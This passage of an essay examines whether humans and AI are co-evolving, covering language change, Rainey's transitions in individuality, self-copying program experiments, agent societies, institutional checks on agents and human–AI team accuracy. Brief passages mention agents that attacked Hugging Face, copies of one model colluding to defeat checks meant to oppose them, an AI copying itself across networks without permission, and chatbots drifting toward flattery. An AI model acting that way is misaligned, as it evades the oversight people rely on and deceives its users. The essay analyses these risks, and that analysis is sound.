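Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. They also observed only half of the loop. Their results suggest that a new model changes what people write, but this could happen simply because the model is better at some tasks or answers in a different style. To show a loop, researchers would also have to show that the model had learned its new behaviour from users whom earlier versions had influenced, and only the AI companies have the data to do that.

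*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) compared unscripted spoken English from before and after 2022. It found that most of the words chatbots overuse had become more common, while increases and decreases among ordinary comparison words roughly balanced. People seem to talk a little more like chatbots, but some of those words were already spreading, so the models may have amplified a trend that people had started.

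Personalised models might weaken the pull towards sameness. In a mathematical model from *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), writers who share one language model can lose most of the variety in their language, whereas personalised models can preserve it. Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both may be right, because a population can hold many different opinions even if nobody's opinions are ever corrected.

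### Whether machines have heredity

Evolution by selection requires heredity, meaning that offspring resemble their parents in the traits that helped the parents succeed. New AI models resemble old ones because developers reuse code, training methods and data, and keep what users liked. If users reward a chatbot for flattery, the next version may well flatter more.

Later models also train on text that earlier ones wrote, but this is a poor kind of inheritance. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) describes how models trained on the output of other models lose rare expressions first. If a phrase appears on average once in a thousand sentences, a sample of a thousand sentences has about a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on a sample without the phrase would never learn it or pass it on. Biologists call such accidental loss drift, which changes a population without adapting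 it to anything.

Unlike an animal breeder, a developer can also drop an unwanted trait in a single generation or copy one from a rival's product. This makes family lines hard to trace, but bacteria also exchange genes and still evolve. A more serious doubt is that machines reproduce, in Lee's words, "mostly with our help, for now". In this respect AI resembles domesticated species such as cattle, which breed largely under human control but have still changed people and been changed by them. Machine heredity is loose and depends on people, but it is sufficient for co-evolution in the wider sense.

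### Whether the influence is mutual

The human side of the relationship is harder to establish than the machine side. Pedreschi and colleagues define human–AI co-evolution as a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. That definition is too broad, since a thermostat and a room also continuously influence each other, but neither evolves. An algorithm that changes someone's mind about what to watch tonight has influenced them, but that influence becomes part of co-evolution only if it affects which habits, skills or institutions people copy and keep.

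Some of the influence probably meets this condition. People pick up words from one another, so a word that chatbots have made popular can spread to people who have never used a chatbot. Programmers who learn their trade from AI tools will teach others what they learned. This is evolution of culture, not of the human body or brain, because far too few generations have passed for genes to respond to language models.

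Humans and machines also have unequal power, but the inequality between groups of people may matter more. A user influences a recommender through one set of choices among millions, while its owner decides what it should maximise and when to retrain it. Pedreschi and colleagues, adapting Marx, ask who owns the "means of recommendation". Even where influence between humanity and AI looks mutual, an individual may have almost no effect on the system that influences them. The company that gains most from this feedback loop may also change less than its users or the recommender.

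All this is enough to reject the claim that people hardly change, though the size of the change is uncertain. It does not affect the claim that people and machines remain separate parties. Cheetahs still eat gazelles, for example, even though the two have co-evolved for a very long time, each making the other faster.

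## Whether people and machines could become one evolving individual

Cheetahs and gazelles remain two species because they reproduce separately. Premise 4 would fail completely only if people and machines began to reproduce as one and natural selection then acted on the whole. Biologists call such an event a transition in individuality. In past transitions, genes that had copied themselves separately came together on chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies.

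### How two microbes became one cell

The closest precedent for a union of people and machines is the complex cell, which makes up every animal and plant and descends from two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. In a viewpoint article, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) describes how the two probably began as a loose association and evolved against each other for a long time, until one engulfed or invaded the other. From then on, the host cell passed the bacterium on to its daughter cells when it divided. A bacterium that harmed its host now also harmed its own descendants, so selection favoured pairs that worked well together.

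Biologists call a union of unrelated partners egalitarian, even if the partners end up unequal. They call a union of relatives, such as the cells of one body, fraternal.

In a transition in individuality, the composite itself, and not just its parts, must have the three ingredients of natural selection: variation, heredity and differential reproduction (some leave more offspring than others). Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, illustrates this with beehives. Hives differ, a hive produces daughter hives, and the daughters resemble it because their bees descend from a single queen. Human societies also differ, and one can replace another, but the winning society spreads without leaving offspring societies that resemble it. Rainey compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain.

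Some biologists think people have already gone through such a transition. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that included Rainey's article, describes a model by Andersson and Czárán in which a closed group of people and its culture became a unit at least half a million years ago. The introduction also calls such scenarios speculative.

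Under Rainey's test, two partners must reproduce jointly to count as one individual, even if they already depend on each other. Most people would starve without wheat, and modern wheat would not last long without farmers, but a farmer who buys new seed every year does not reproduce jointly with the crop. A family that saves its own seed and hands it down with the farm comes closer, because its descendants grow the descendants of the same wheat.

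### Merging as a source of complexity

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research team at Google, thinks mergers are routine. He builds on symbiogenesis, the idea championed by the biologist Lynn Margulis that new kinds of organism arise when existing ones combine. An announcement of one of his lectures, Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), suggests that small self-copying entities merging into ever larger ones may be "the creative engine behind biological evolution".

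He set out the claim more fully in an interview with the design theorist Benjamin Bratton (Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, in *What Is Intelligence?*). In his view, the transitions in the textbooks are only the largest of many mergers. He also counts viruses whose DNA has settled permanently in an animal's genome, and termites, which can eat wood because an organism in their gut digests it. Technology grows in the same way, since nobody could make a stone-tipped spear before there were stone points. Each merger supplies a part for later ones, so he expects mergers to speed up. Ten parts can form 45 different pairs and twenty can form 190, although most of those pairs will be useless.

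Agüera y Arcas regards a symbiosis of people and AI as the next major stage. He rejects the idea that a new kind of entity must replace the old one, calling it "dominance-hierarchy thinking". Bacteria, for example, survived the arrival of complex cells and gained new places to live, such as the guts of animals.

This is reassuring about bacteria as a group, but less so about any particular species, and he acknowledges that the history of life includes die-offs and collapses. Bacteria also survived partly because complex cells had no use for most of the places where bacteria live, whereas the machines that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would compete with people for land and energy.

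His standard for a new stage is also looser than Rainey's. He judges a merger by how much it changes the planet, and cites the Industrial Revolution as a very large change. Steam engines transformed the Earth without forming a single line of descent with their owners, and AI could do the same with premise 4 still true.

### Self-copying programs from random bytes

The best-known evidence for his view comes from a computer experiment. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Each string is a program in an extended version of Brainfuck, a programming language with very few commands. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers along the string, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or repeat a section. The other values do nothing,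 except that a zero can end a loop.

The computer picks two strings at random, joins them end to end and runs the result as one program. Because the program and its data share the same 128 bytes, running it can rewrite either half. The computer then cuts the string in the middle and returns both halves to the pool. It never adds or removes strings, and it does not score them or reward copying.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the pool within 16,000 rounds. The team detected these takeovers by compressing the whole pool, since many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. One successful program copied itself backwards into the neighbouring string, which worked because its instructions read the same in both directions.

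Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reported a talk in which Agüera y Arcas said that self-copying programs appeared after "a few million interactions". The number varies greatly between versions of the experiment. If every string takes part once per round, a round has 65,536 interactions, and 16,000 rounds have about a billion. In one run that the team traced byte by byte, a self-copier appeared around round 2,355, or after about 150 million interactions on the same assumption.

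Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether self-copiers were already present in the random starting bytes or came from random changes to single bytes. Takeovers were about as common when the computer made no random changes. Only 3 of 1,000 runs (0.3%) had a takeover in the first 128 rounds, compared with 22% when the team planted one working self-copier at the start. They concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

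The result also depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, no self-copier appeared in billions of executions, although planted ones quickly took over. The shortest self-copier the team could write by hand was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, which may be too long to arise by chance.

### The second look at the experiment

In July 2026 Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published results that weaken the case for merging. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a new detector that can recognise a single self-copier before it spreads. The detector runs a program next to random bytes, takes the copy, runs that next to new random bytes, and so on for five generations. It repeats this several times and counts how many bytes survive in the same places.

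The detector let the team compare interacting programs with random strings that did not interact. The table shows how many programs, on average, the team tested before finding the first self-copier. These tests used a slightly different version of the language.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs that run in pairs and rewrite each other | 5 million |
| Random strings, every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
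| Random strings, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two pointers exactly one string apart, so a program copies itself into its neighbour. Five million programs correspond to about 2.5 million interactions, since each interaction changes two programs.

The comparison in the last two rows is not entirely fair, because people who already understood the language chose which bytes to favour. Without that help, random search was about six times slower than interaction. In a separate, more convincing test, Knierim and colleagues cancelled every interaction that built mergers beyond a set complexity. They defined a merger as copying, in one go, a run of bytes that had not been copied together before. Self-copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits,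 but they no longer took over the pool.

Merging therefore helped self-copiers spread, but they could arise without it. Knierim and colleagues still believe that combining genetic material is powerful in living things, but they no longer consider this experiment a good model of it. The case for merging now depends mainly on evidence from real organisms. The complex cell is very strong evidence that a merger can matter enormously, but one example doesn't show that merging drives complexity in general.

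Even on its original interpretation, the experiment provides little evidence about people. A successful program copies itself over its neighbour. The team writes this as S + F → 2S, where a self-copier S meets another program F, its "food", and two copies of S remain. F contributes only the space it occupied. This is much closer to the replacement Agüera y Arcas rejects than to the partnership he expects.

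The strings also cannot change the rules that run them. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this fixed interpreter with the mathematician Nils Barricelli's earlier experiments, in which the rules of interaction were less separate from the evolving population. People can decide which machines to copy and on what terms, and the pool of strings has no equivalent to that decision.

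### AI as something people produced

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that growing interdependence could turn people and AI into "an integrated evolutionary individual subject to selection at the collective level". They use the complex cell as their model. AI might come to coordinate memory and decisions, while people supplied the bodies, energy and offspring. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, a summary on the website of Rainey's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, adds that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI.

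On his blog, Bownds (2025) takes the article to suggest that competition between cultures could become faster competition between hybrids of a culture and its AI. But by Rainey's squirrel standard, a hybrid that outcompetes its neighbours is an evolutionary individual only if it also leaves offspring hybrids.

The comparison with the cell has an obvious weakness, since the bacterium had its own ancestors before it met the archaeon, whereas people made AI. Rainey (2026) tries to address this in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. He calls a transition autogenic if the lineage itself produces a new component, which parents then pass on to their offspring.

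Most things that lineages produce do not lead to a transition. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, the copy can take on a new function, but it remains part of the same organism. Language passes from one generation to the next and has changed human evolution, yet speakers and their language have not become a new kind of individual.

Transmissible cancers are a very different case, in which living tumour cells pass from one animal to another. They occur in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. Each began as a cell in one animal's body and now has its own line of descent, which mutates and adapts while harming its hosts. This shows that a new lineage can start inside an existing organism. But the tumour reproduces separately from its host, whereas an autogenic transition requires the new component to become part of the host's reproduction. Rainey points to experiments with microbes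 in which mutant cells that exploited a simple group came, under the right conditions, to found new groups, much as seeds do.

The cancers also show that a lineage's origin does not determine whether it helps or harms the group it came from. An AI system that copied itself from one network to another without permission would be a product of humans in the same sense that the tumour is a product of a dog. Premise 4 would still be true, but the system would fit the apocalyptic account very well.

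### Rainey's three routes

Rainey describes three ways in which AI could become involved in human evolution, and only two of them could produce a new individual.

The first is powerful AI that lasts a long time but does not reproduce. He thinks current language models broadly fit this. Companies retrain them, keep the improvements and learn from users, a pattern he calls "persistence without descent". Such a system can still influence which people have children. For instance, a matchmaking program used by half a country might favour people who write good profiles.

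This route does not produce a new individual because a person and an AI do not reproduce as a unit. If one system serves a billion people for a century, the people have children, but there is still only one system. Selection could favour people who get on well with the AI, as it favoured adults who could digest milk, but there is no population of human–AI units for it to act on. Counting each new version of a model as the offspring of the last would not change this, because the company gives the new version to everyone, regardless of who their parents are.

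Rainey mentions a borderline case in which institutions allow people to reproduce only together with a particular AI system, which would closely link the success of the people and the machine. He still places this case largely outside full individuality because the composite itself does not reproduce.

The second route begins with AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve as lineages of their own. They might then form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did. Because the partners' interests could diverge, Rainey expects these partnerships to need policing, sanctions or the freedom to choose another partner. This route could eventually refute premise 4, but it would first make the premise truer than it is now, because self-copying AI would be a separate party with its own evolutionary interests. Such AI could pass through thousands of generations before a human child grew up.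 People would have to survive this period of separate evolution before a merger could protect them.

The third route is the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Each child inherits an AI system derived from those its parents used. A reliable rule of transmission is enough, so the AI does not have to enter the child's DNA. In his 2023 article, Rainey imagined a law requiring that everyone have an AI device and that the contents of the parents' devices be copied to the child's. He noted that parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions.

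Rainey calls an outside rule of this kind a scaffold, and he illustrates it with an experiment on bacteria. Sixty small wells each held a mixture of two strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green, so an equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours the experimenters chose 30 wells, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used them to start 60 new wells. When they chose the wells at random, green took over everywhere within 35 rounds because it grew slightly faster. The mixtures lasted when the experimenters chose the yellowest wells instead.

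The bacteria had no tendency to stay together. The experimenters made each mixture behave like an individual by giving it boundaries and offspring. Rainey expects longer selection to favour interactions that keep the mixture stable without outside help, but his evidence for this comes from a mathematical model, not these bacteria.

A law could likewise give human–AI pairs offspring, but families would be harder to control than bacteria. Parents might wipe the device, and a teenager might switch to another company's product. The law would also have to survive many changes of government before selection had much effect.

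Rainey considers the objection that people have always made tools, such as hammers, and handed them down. He replies that AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so people and AI could become dependent on each other much faster. That is a good reason to expect a closer partnership, but it does not affect heredity, since a son can inherit a hammer as reliably as a phone. It seems better to treat individuality as a matter of degree. A family and its heirloom hammer have very little individuality as a unit, because the hammer hardly affects how many children the family has. A family and an inherited AI that guided its owner's health, work and choice of partner could have much more.

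### Companies that leave offspring

The 2026 article also considers businesses, which vary and compete but, as Rainey notes, do not usually reproduce. That could change if a company stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system. The owners could copy the system to a new place and recruit new staff, and the new company would resemble its parent. Competition would then favour the company–AI combinations that left the most successful copies.

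Franchise chains already do something similar with manuals and training courses, and AI could make the copies far more exact. This seems a more likely start than a law about children's devices, because companies have an immediate reason to copy a system that makes money. But staff would join and leave without being descended from earlier staff, so the new company would inherit nearly everything through its software. It might be better described as an evolving AI lineage that hires people than as a merger of people and AI.

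### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil expects a more literal merger. According to *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, he divides the history of the universe into six epochs, from physics and chemistry to the spread of intelligence throughout the universe. In the fifth epoch, human intelligence merges with technology. He expects tiny machines in the brain to connect its outer layer to computers elsewhere, so that people would think partly with their own nerve cells and partly with those computers.

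*Quantum Leaps* argues that Kurzweil's dates are obsolete because scientists are still far from understanding the brain, let alone simulating it. This is a weak objection to his date for human-level machine intelligence, since language models improved without simulating a brain. It is a better objection to merging people with machines, because a device that shares in someone's thinking has to exchange far more than simple commands with the brain.

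Existing brain implants do much less. Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant into a patient in January 2024. The device had about a thousand electrodes, while the human brain has some 86 billion nerve cells. Such implants mainly help people with paralysis move a cursor, type or speak through a computer by attempting a movement. This can be life-changing for someone who cannot move or talk, but nothing publicly demonstrated by 2026 comes close to a mind that runs partly on outside computers.

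Even a much better implant would fail Rainey's test, because a woman with a perfect link to a computer would still give birth to a child without one. Rainey's inherited AI would not need to be inside the body and could stay on a phone. The mitochondrion became part of the cell's line of descent because the cell passed it on, and living inside a host would not have been enough. By contrast, if whole minds could be copied into computers, which is Kurzweil's more distant hope, they could evolve without having children, since they could be copied with small changes and some copies would do better than others.

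Kurzweil could reasonably answer that he is concerned with humans and machines thinking as one, not reproducing as one. Responding to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) makes the same distinction in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asking what further organisation a human–AI composite would need to become a cognitive individual, even if it already had some properties of an evolutionary one.

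For the argument about disaster, whether people and machines think as one may matter more. A person whose plans ran partly on a machine would not face that machine as an opponent, but she could still face all the others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not part of anyone's mind, and implants in millions of people would not have changed that. Similarly, after one kind of bacterium became the mitochondrion, countless others went on living separately, and some cause disease.

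### A child with an AI tutor

Suppose a girl starts using an AI tutor at age five. It keeps a record of her mistakes, adjusts its explanations and recommends what to study. By eighteen she thinks differently because of it, and it has thirteen years of notes on how she learns. This is about as close a partnership as a child could have with AI today.

The pair partly meets the condition of variation. Her tutor's notes differ from those kept by the tutor of the boy next door, but both tutors run on the same model, which the company also supplies to millions of other children. Most of what the tutor can do is therefore the same across pairs.

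The student and her AI tutor do not meet the condition of differential reproduction as a pair. The tutor may affect her exam results, her career and perhaps how many children she has, but those children are her offspring, not new student-tutor pairs. The company may copy the model more widely if the tutor is popular, but it judges popularity by subscriptions, regardless of how many children its customers have.

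Heredity fails too. When she has a daughter, the daughter gets whatever tutor is on sale at the time, built from the records of millions of strangers. Plant and animal breeders use a simple equation that shows why this matters:

change in the next generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the parents' average differs from the population average, counting each parent once for every child. Heritability is the fraction of that difference that reappears in the children. Suppose mothers with unusually patient tutors have more children, so that the selection differential is 10 points on a patience scale. If their children's tutors inherit half the difference, average patience rises by 5 points. If the company gives every child the same new tutor, heritability is zero, so selection does not change average patience, however many children those mothers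 have.

Under Rainey's imaginary law, the daughter's tutor would start with a copy of her mother's, and the pair would begin to meet all three conditions. He calls such transitions "imminently realizable", and a parliament could indeed pass the law within a year, but selection among the pairs would take much longer. If one kind of pair began as 1% of the population and left 10% more offspring pairs than the rest, which would be a very large advantage, it would need about 48 generations to make up half the population. That is about 1,200 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

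Most people in the dispute over the Singularity expect the decisive events within decades, so this kind of merger would come far too late to prevent a conflict with superintelligent machines. Companies that reproduce could evolve faster, because they would not have to wait for children to grow up. If one kind of company–AI combination produced 10% more copies than its rivals every month, its share of the total would grow from 1% to half in about four years.

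## Intelligence as a society of people and machines

People and machines could also remain separate and still form one society. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all members of a research team at Google, expect the next leap in intelligence to take this form. In their essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026, they call the usual picture of the Singularity, in which one enormous mind improves itself until it is godlike, "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

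Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. AI continues this series, in their view, because developers build it from the record of human social thought. They therefore expect the next leap to come from a great many minds interacting, including human ones. They imagine eight billion people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

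The claims that there will be many minds and that people will be among them need separate support. A society made up only of machines would also have many minds, and Yudkowsky and Soares could fear it as much as they fear a single machine. The idea of a society of minds weakens premise 4 only if people have a real part in that society.

### Earlier leaps in intelligence

Evans and colleagues begin with primates, whose intelligence increased with the size of their groups, not with the difficulty of their habitats. Language then let each generation start from what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people for longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so Evans and colleagues consider the accounting system more intelligent than the scribe.

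Social organisation explains the later leaps well, but the earlier ones only in part. The scribe's brain was much like that of a hunter thousands of years earlier, and the difference lay in the organisation around him. For primates, the essay relies on the social brain hypothesis, which holds that life in larger groups favoured animals with larger brains. Social life caused that change, but the change was still an improvement to individual brains. Language needed a suitable brain too, since chimpanzees that grow up among people do not learn to talk.

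Even a historical pattern without exceptions might not continue, because people organised partly for lack of alternatives. Nobody could enlarge the scribe's memory or make copies of him, and he could pass on his knowledge only by speaking, writing or showing someone. Genewein and colleagues point out that engineers can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, and that identical copies can share what they learn without putting it into words. AI systems may also be able to change their own designs quickly, which Genewein and colleagues think could matter much more for AI than genetic changes have mattered for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared. A company can train a better model or run more copies of the one it has, and human history offers little evidence about which will work better.

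In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme (2026) objects that groups also produce collective stupidity. He cites the diminishing returns in academic science and suggests that intelligence and stupidity may now cancel out, so that neither people nor agents will make much more progress. He admits that nobody knows whether this is true. His better point is that AI may soon diverge from its human model, which would make analogies with human society useless.

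In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to that of Evans and colleagues, but without relying on history. Like Pinker, he argues that no system can learn about the outside world by thought alone. He therefore expects intelligence to grow mainly through billions of people interacting with the world, each other and their technology. But a machine could also interact with the world through sensors, laboratories and robots.

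### AI as a record of human thought

Evans and colleagues describe a language model as a compressed record of human communication. That is accurate for the training on human writing, but less so for the later training, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later training has begun to use as much computing power as the first, or more, so a growing share of a model's ability may come from practice instead of human writing.

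In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) studied how AI agents use human culture. She drew on 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the first twelve days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and studied three agents closely. For example, Islamic scholars traditionally judge a saying of the Prophet by the chain of people who passed it on, and agents on Moltbook adapted this method into a security procedure for checking new software and their own memory files. Lewis concludes that agents tend to use human culture as a source of metaphors for engineering, rather than as a tradition to follow or hand down.

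Three agents are a very small sample, but her examples show that a system can be built from human material without being a member of human society.

Machines might also organise mostly among themselves. Genewein and colleagues describe fully automated corporations made up of many AI agents, but leave open how people would fit in. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management than a human one. Evans and colleagues also expect many minds, most of them non-biological.

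### Debate inside one model

The essay's main evidence comes from an experiment that Evans and Agüera y Arcas ran with three others. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines the text that reasoning models produce before they answer. It compares two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following.

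Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four signs of conversation: questions followed by answers, changes of approach, conflicts between viewpoints, and attempts to reconcile them. After adjustment for the problem and text length, DeepSeek-R1 was 34 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to produce repeated questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to change approach repeatedly. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. QwQ-32B also produced 29 points more conflict, but Kim and colleagues list no significant difference for DeepSeek-R1.

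Gemini also divided each text among imagined speakers and rated their personalities. On transcripts of real debates without the speakers' names, it assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker when there were two and 69% when there were four. The imagined speakers in the reasoning models' text differed more in agreeableness and anxiety than those in the ordinary models' text, but less in conscientiousness. The test on real debates shows that Gemini can tell speakers apart when a text has several, but not that a text from one model contains any.

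Kim and colleagues altered a smaller model to test whether conversation helps good reasoning or merely accompanies it. They identified a pattern of internal activity linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation, and strengthened it while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

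Strengthening the pattern doubled the score, raising accuracy by almost 28 points, and added about one conflict between viewpoints per text. Suppressing it removed slightly more than one conflict but lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. If conflict had caused the improvement, removing it should have lowered accuracy more. Questions followed by answers fit the results better, since they rose by about 2.2 per text when the pattern was strengthened and fell by only 0.8 when it was suppressed, but people also ask themselves questions when they work alone. The strengthened model also checked its results almost six more times per text. The team estimates that checking, backtracking and similar behaviors account for only a little over a fifth of the gain, so most of it remains unexplained.

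Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the puzzles. They rewarded correct answers in the right format but did not reward conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more common. Changes of approach increased until about step 160 and then declined.

In another version, they first gave the model either 500 examples of characters solving puzzles together or correct solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of training, accuracy was 38% with the conversations and 28% with the monologues. A second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, reached 40% with the conversations and 18% with the monologues after 150 steps. This is the best evidence that a conversational form helps a model learn, because the problems and answers were the same. But the Qwen model given neither kind of example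 eventually caught up with the one given conversations.

The experiments are stronger evidence of useful self-questioning than of a society. Kim and colleagues count phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right" as conflict between viewpoints, but one person working alone might write the same words. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, warn that words like "beliefs" and "goals" are human interpretations of mathematical operations and do not explain how those operations work. The same caution applies to "voices". Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion.

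Evans and colleagues are less careful when they write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of leading reasoning models on hard problems. The interventions used much smaller models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles, and the evidence for the leading models is a statistical association.

### From one model to many

Even if the text really is a debate, its participants share one model, one record of what has been said and one reward. Members of a society have different information and interests, so they can teach each other, but they also lie, bargain and form factions. A study of one model cannot show how separate minds would cope with that.

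Experiments with several agents are more relevant, and their results are mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues in which several copies of a model criticised one another's answers and made fewer mathematical and factual errors. In *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a very small model scored 42 on arithmetic when working alone and 72 after two rounds of debate. A larger model dropped from 63 after the first round to 52.5 after the second. Some of the gain from debate may come from having several attempts, which a vote among independent answers would also provide.

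Debate can also eliminate correct answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared ten copies of a reasoning model that debated one another with copies that each corrected their own work alone. On one set of questions, the share that at least one copy answered correctly fell from 75% to 73% after debate, but stayed at 75% when the copies worked alone. On a harder set, debate helped. Each set had only 100 questions, so the loss amounts to two questions, but it fits a broader pattern. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites studies in which groups of agents developed collective biases, and others in which dense communication made groups settle on scientific ideas too early.

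*Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) argues that group reasoning works only under certain conditions, such as members criticising each other and giving way to better arguments. Copies of one model may agree too easily to meet these conditions. Adding agents therefore does not automatically make a society more intelligent, and how people arrange them matters a great deal.

### Governing agents through roles

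Companies shape a model's behaviour largely by training it on people's ratings of its answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents. Their main proposal is "institutional alignment", in which people design roles with fixed duties for agents to fill. They think a courtroom, for example, works no matter who fills the roles of judge, attorneys and jury.

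Some of the roles would exist to check others. A labour department's AI might test whether a company's hiring program disadvantages some group of applicants, and a court's AI might examine the risk assessments of an AI that the government uses. Private systems would also check public ones, and people would hold some roles. The model is the American constitution, in which each branch of government checks the others. Proponents warn that without such systems, financial regulators would be sending business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate trading platforms that use AI to collude.

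A system of checks can tolerate some bad members, whereas training has to work on nearly every agent. But the checks must not fail together. Suppose three auditors each miss 10% of violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same violation only 0.1% of the time. If they run on the same model and have the same blind spot, all three miss the same 10%. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so opposing roles could easily go to copies of one system.

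Copies might also cooperate when they are supposed to compete, as hundreds of agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. American officials check each other partly because they have their own careers and ambitions. They also fear punishment, and it is not obvious what would replace that fear for an agent. In one digital society that Genewein and colleagues describe, death might have almost no consequences because a perfect backup could replace whoever died. Human courts also depend on who fills the roles, since a bribed judge can ruin a trial even under excellent rules.

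The number of agents makes the human roles especially hard to fill. A trillion agents would mean 125 for each of eight billion people. If every agent produced ten minutes of reading a day, each person would need almost 21 hours a day to read their share. Machines would have to do most of the checking, and people could at best write the rules, inspect samples and hear appeals. Evans and colleagues report no test of such an arrangement. It is a promising addition to training, but they have not shown that it could replace training.

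### What happened to chess teams

Evans and colleagues call teams of people and machines "centaurs", a term chess players already used. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, and a year later he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess shortly before, but the computers cancelled out much of his advantage, and the match ended in a 3–3 draw.

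In 2005, an online chess tournament let people and computers compete in any combination, much as Vinge had proposed. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

That advantage did not last. Chess programs became so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, the great majority of games now end in draws. People can still choose openings and decide which positions deserve more computing time, but this rarely changes the result. Chess suits machines unusually well because its rules are fixed and the winner is clear, but its history is close to what Licklider expected for thinking in general, with people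 and machines working together productively until the machines no longer benefit from human help.

### When a person still improves the result

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on joint human–AI systems. According to Margondai and colleagues, the joint systems performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and her colleagues found losses in decision-making tasks and more promising results in creative tasks, though far fewer experiments covered creative tasks.

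The results varied widely, and most of the experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so the averages are a poor guide to current AI. The finding that results depend on relative ability is easier to generalise. Suppose an AI classifies 90 of 100 cases correctly and a person 80, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 cases, with the AI right on 18 and the person right on 8. The person improves on the AI's score only if she overrules it correctly more times than she overrules it mistakenly. If she overrules it in a random half of the disagreements, the team gets 85 cases right, compared with 90 for the AI alone.

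*Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours combining independent judgements over giving people the AI's advice. In one such method, a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. The table shows how accurate this method would be if both people were right 80% of the time and all errors were unrelated.

| Who decides | AI is 90% accurate | AI is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
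| AI alone | 90% | 99% |
| One person, who overrules the AI in a random half of disagreements | 85% | 89.5% |
| A second person, who settles disagreements | 92.8% | 95.7% |

The same procedure produces better results than the weaker AI alone but worse results than the stronger one alone. A joint system that once worked well may therefore need retesting whenever its model improves.

In practice, a person's errors are rarely unrelated to an AI's, which reduces what the person can add. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) tested this on image classification. When the errors were only weakly correlated, combining the person's and the AI's answers gained 4.2 percentage points. Always following the AI would have been 78.4% accurate, 3.9 points lower than the combination. When the errors were more strongly correlated, the gain was 0.3 points and not statistically significant.

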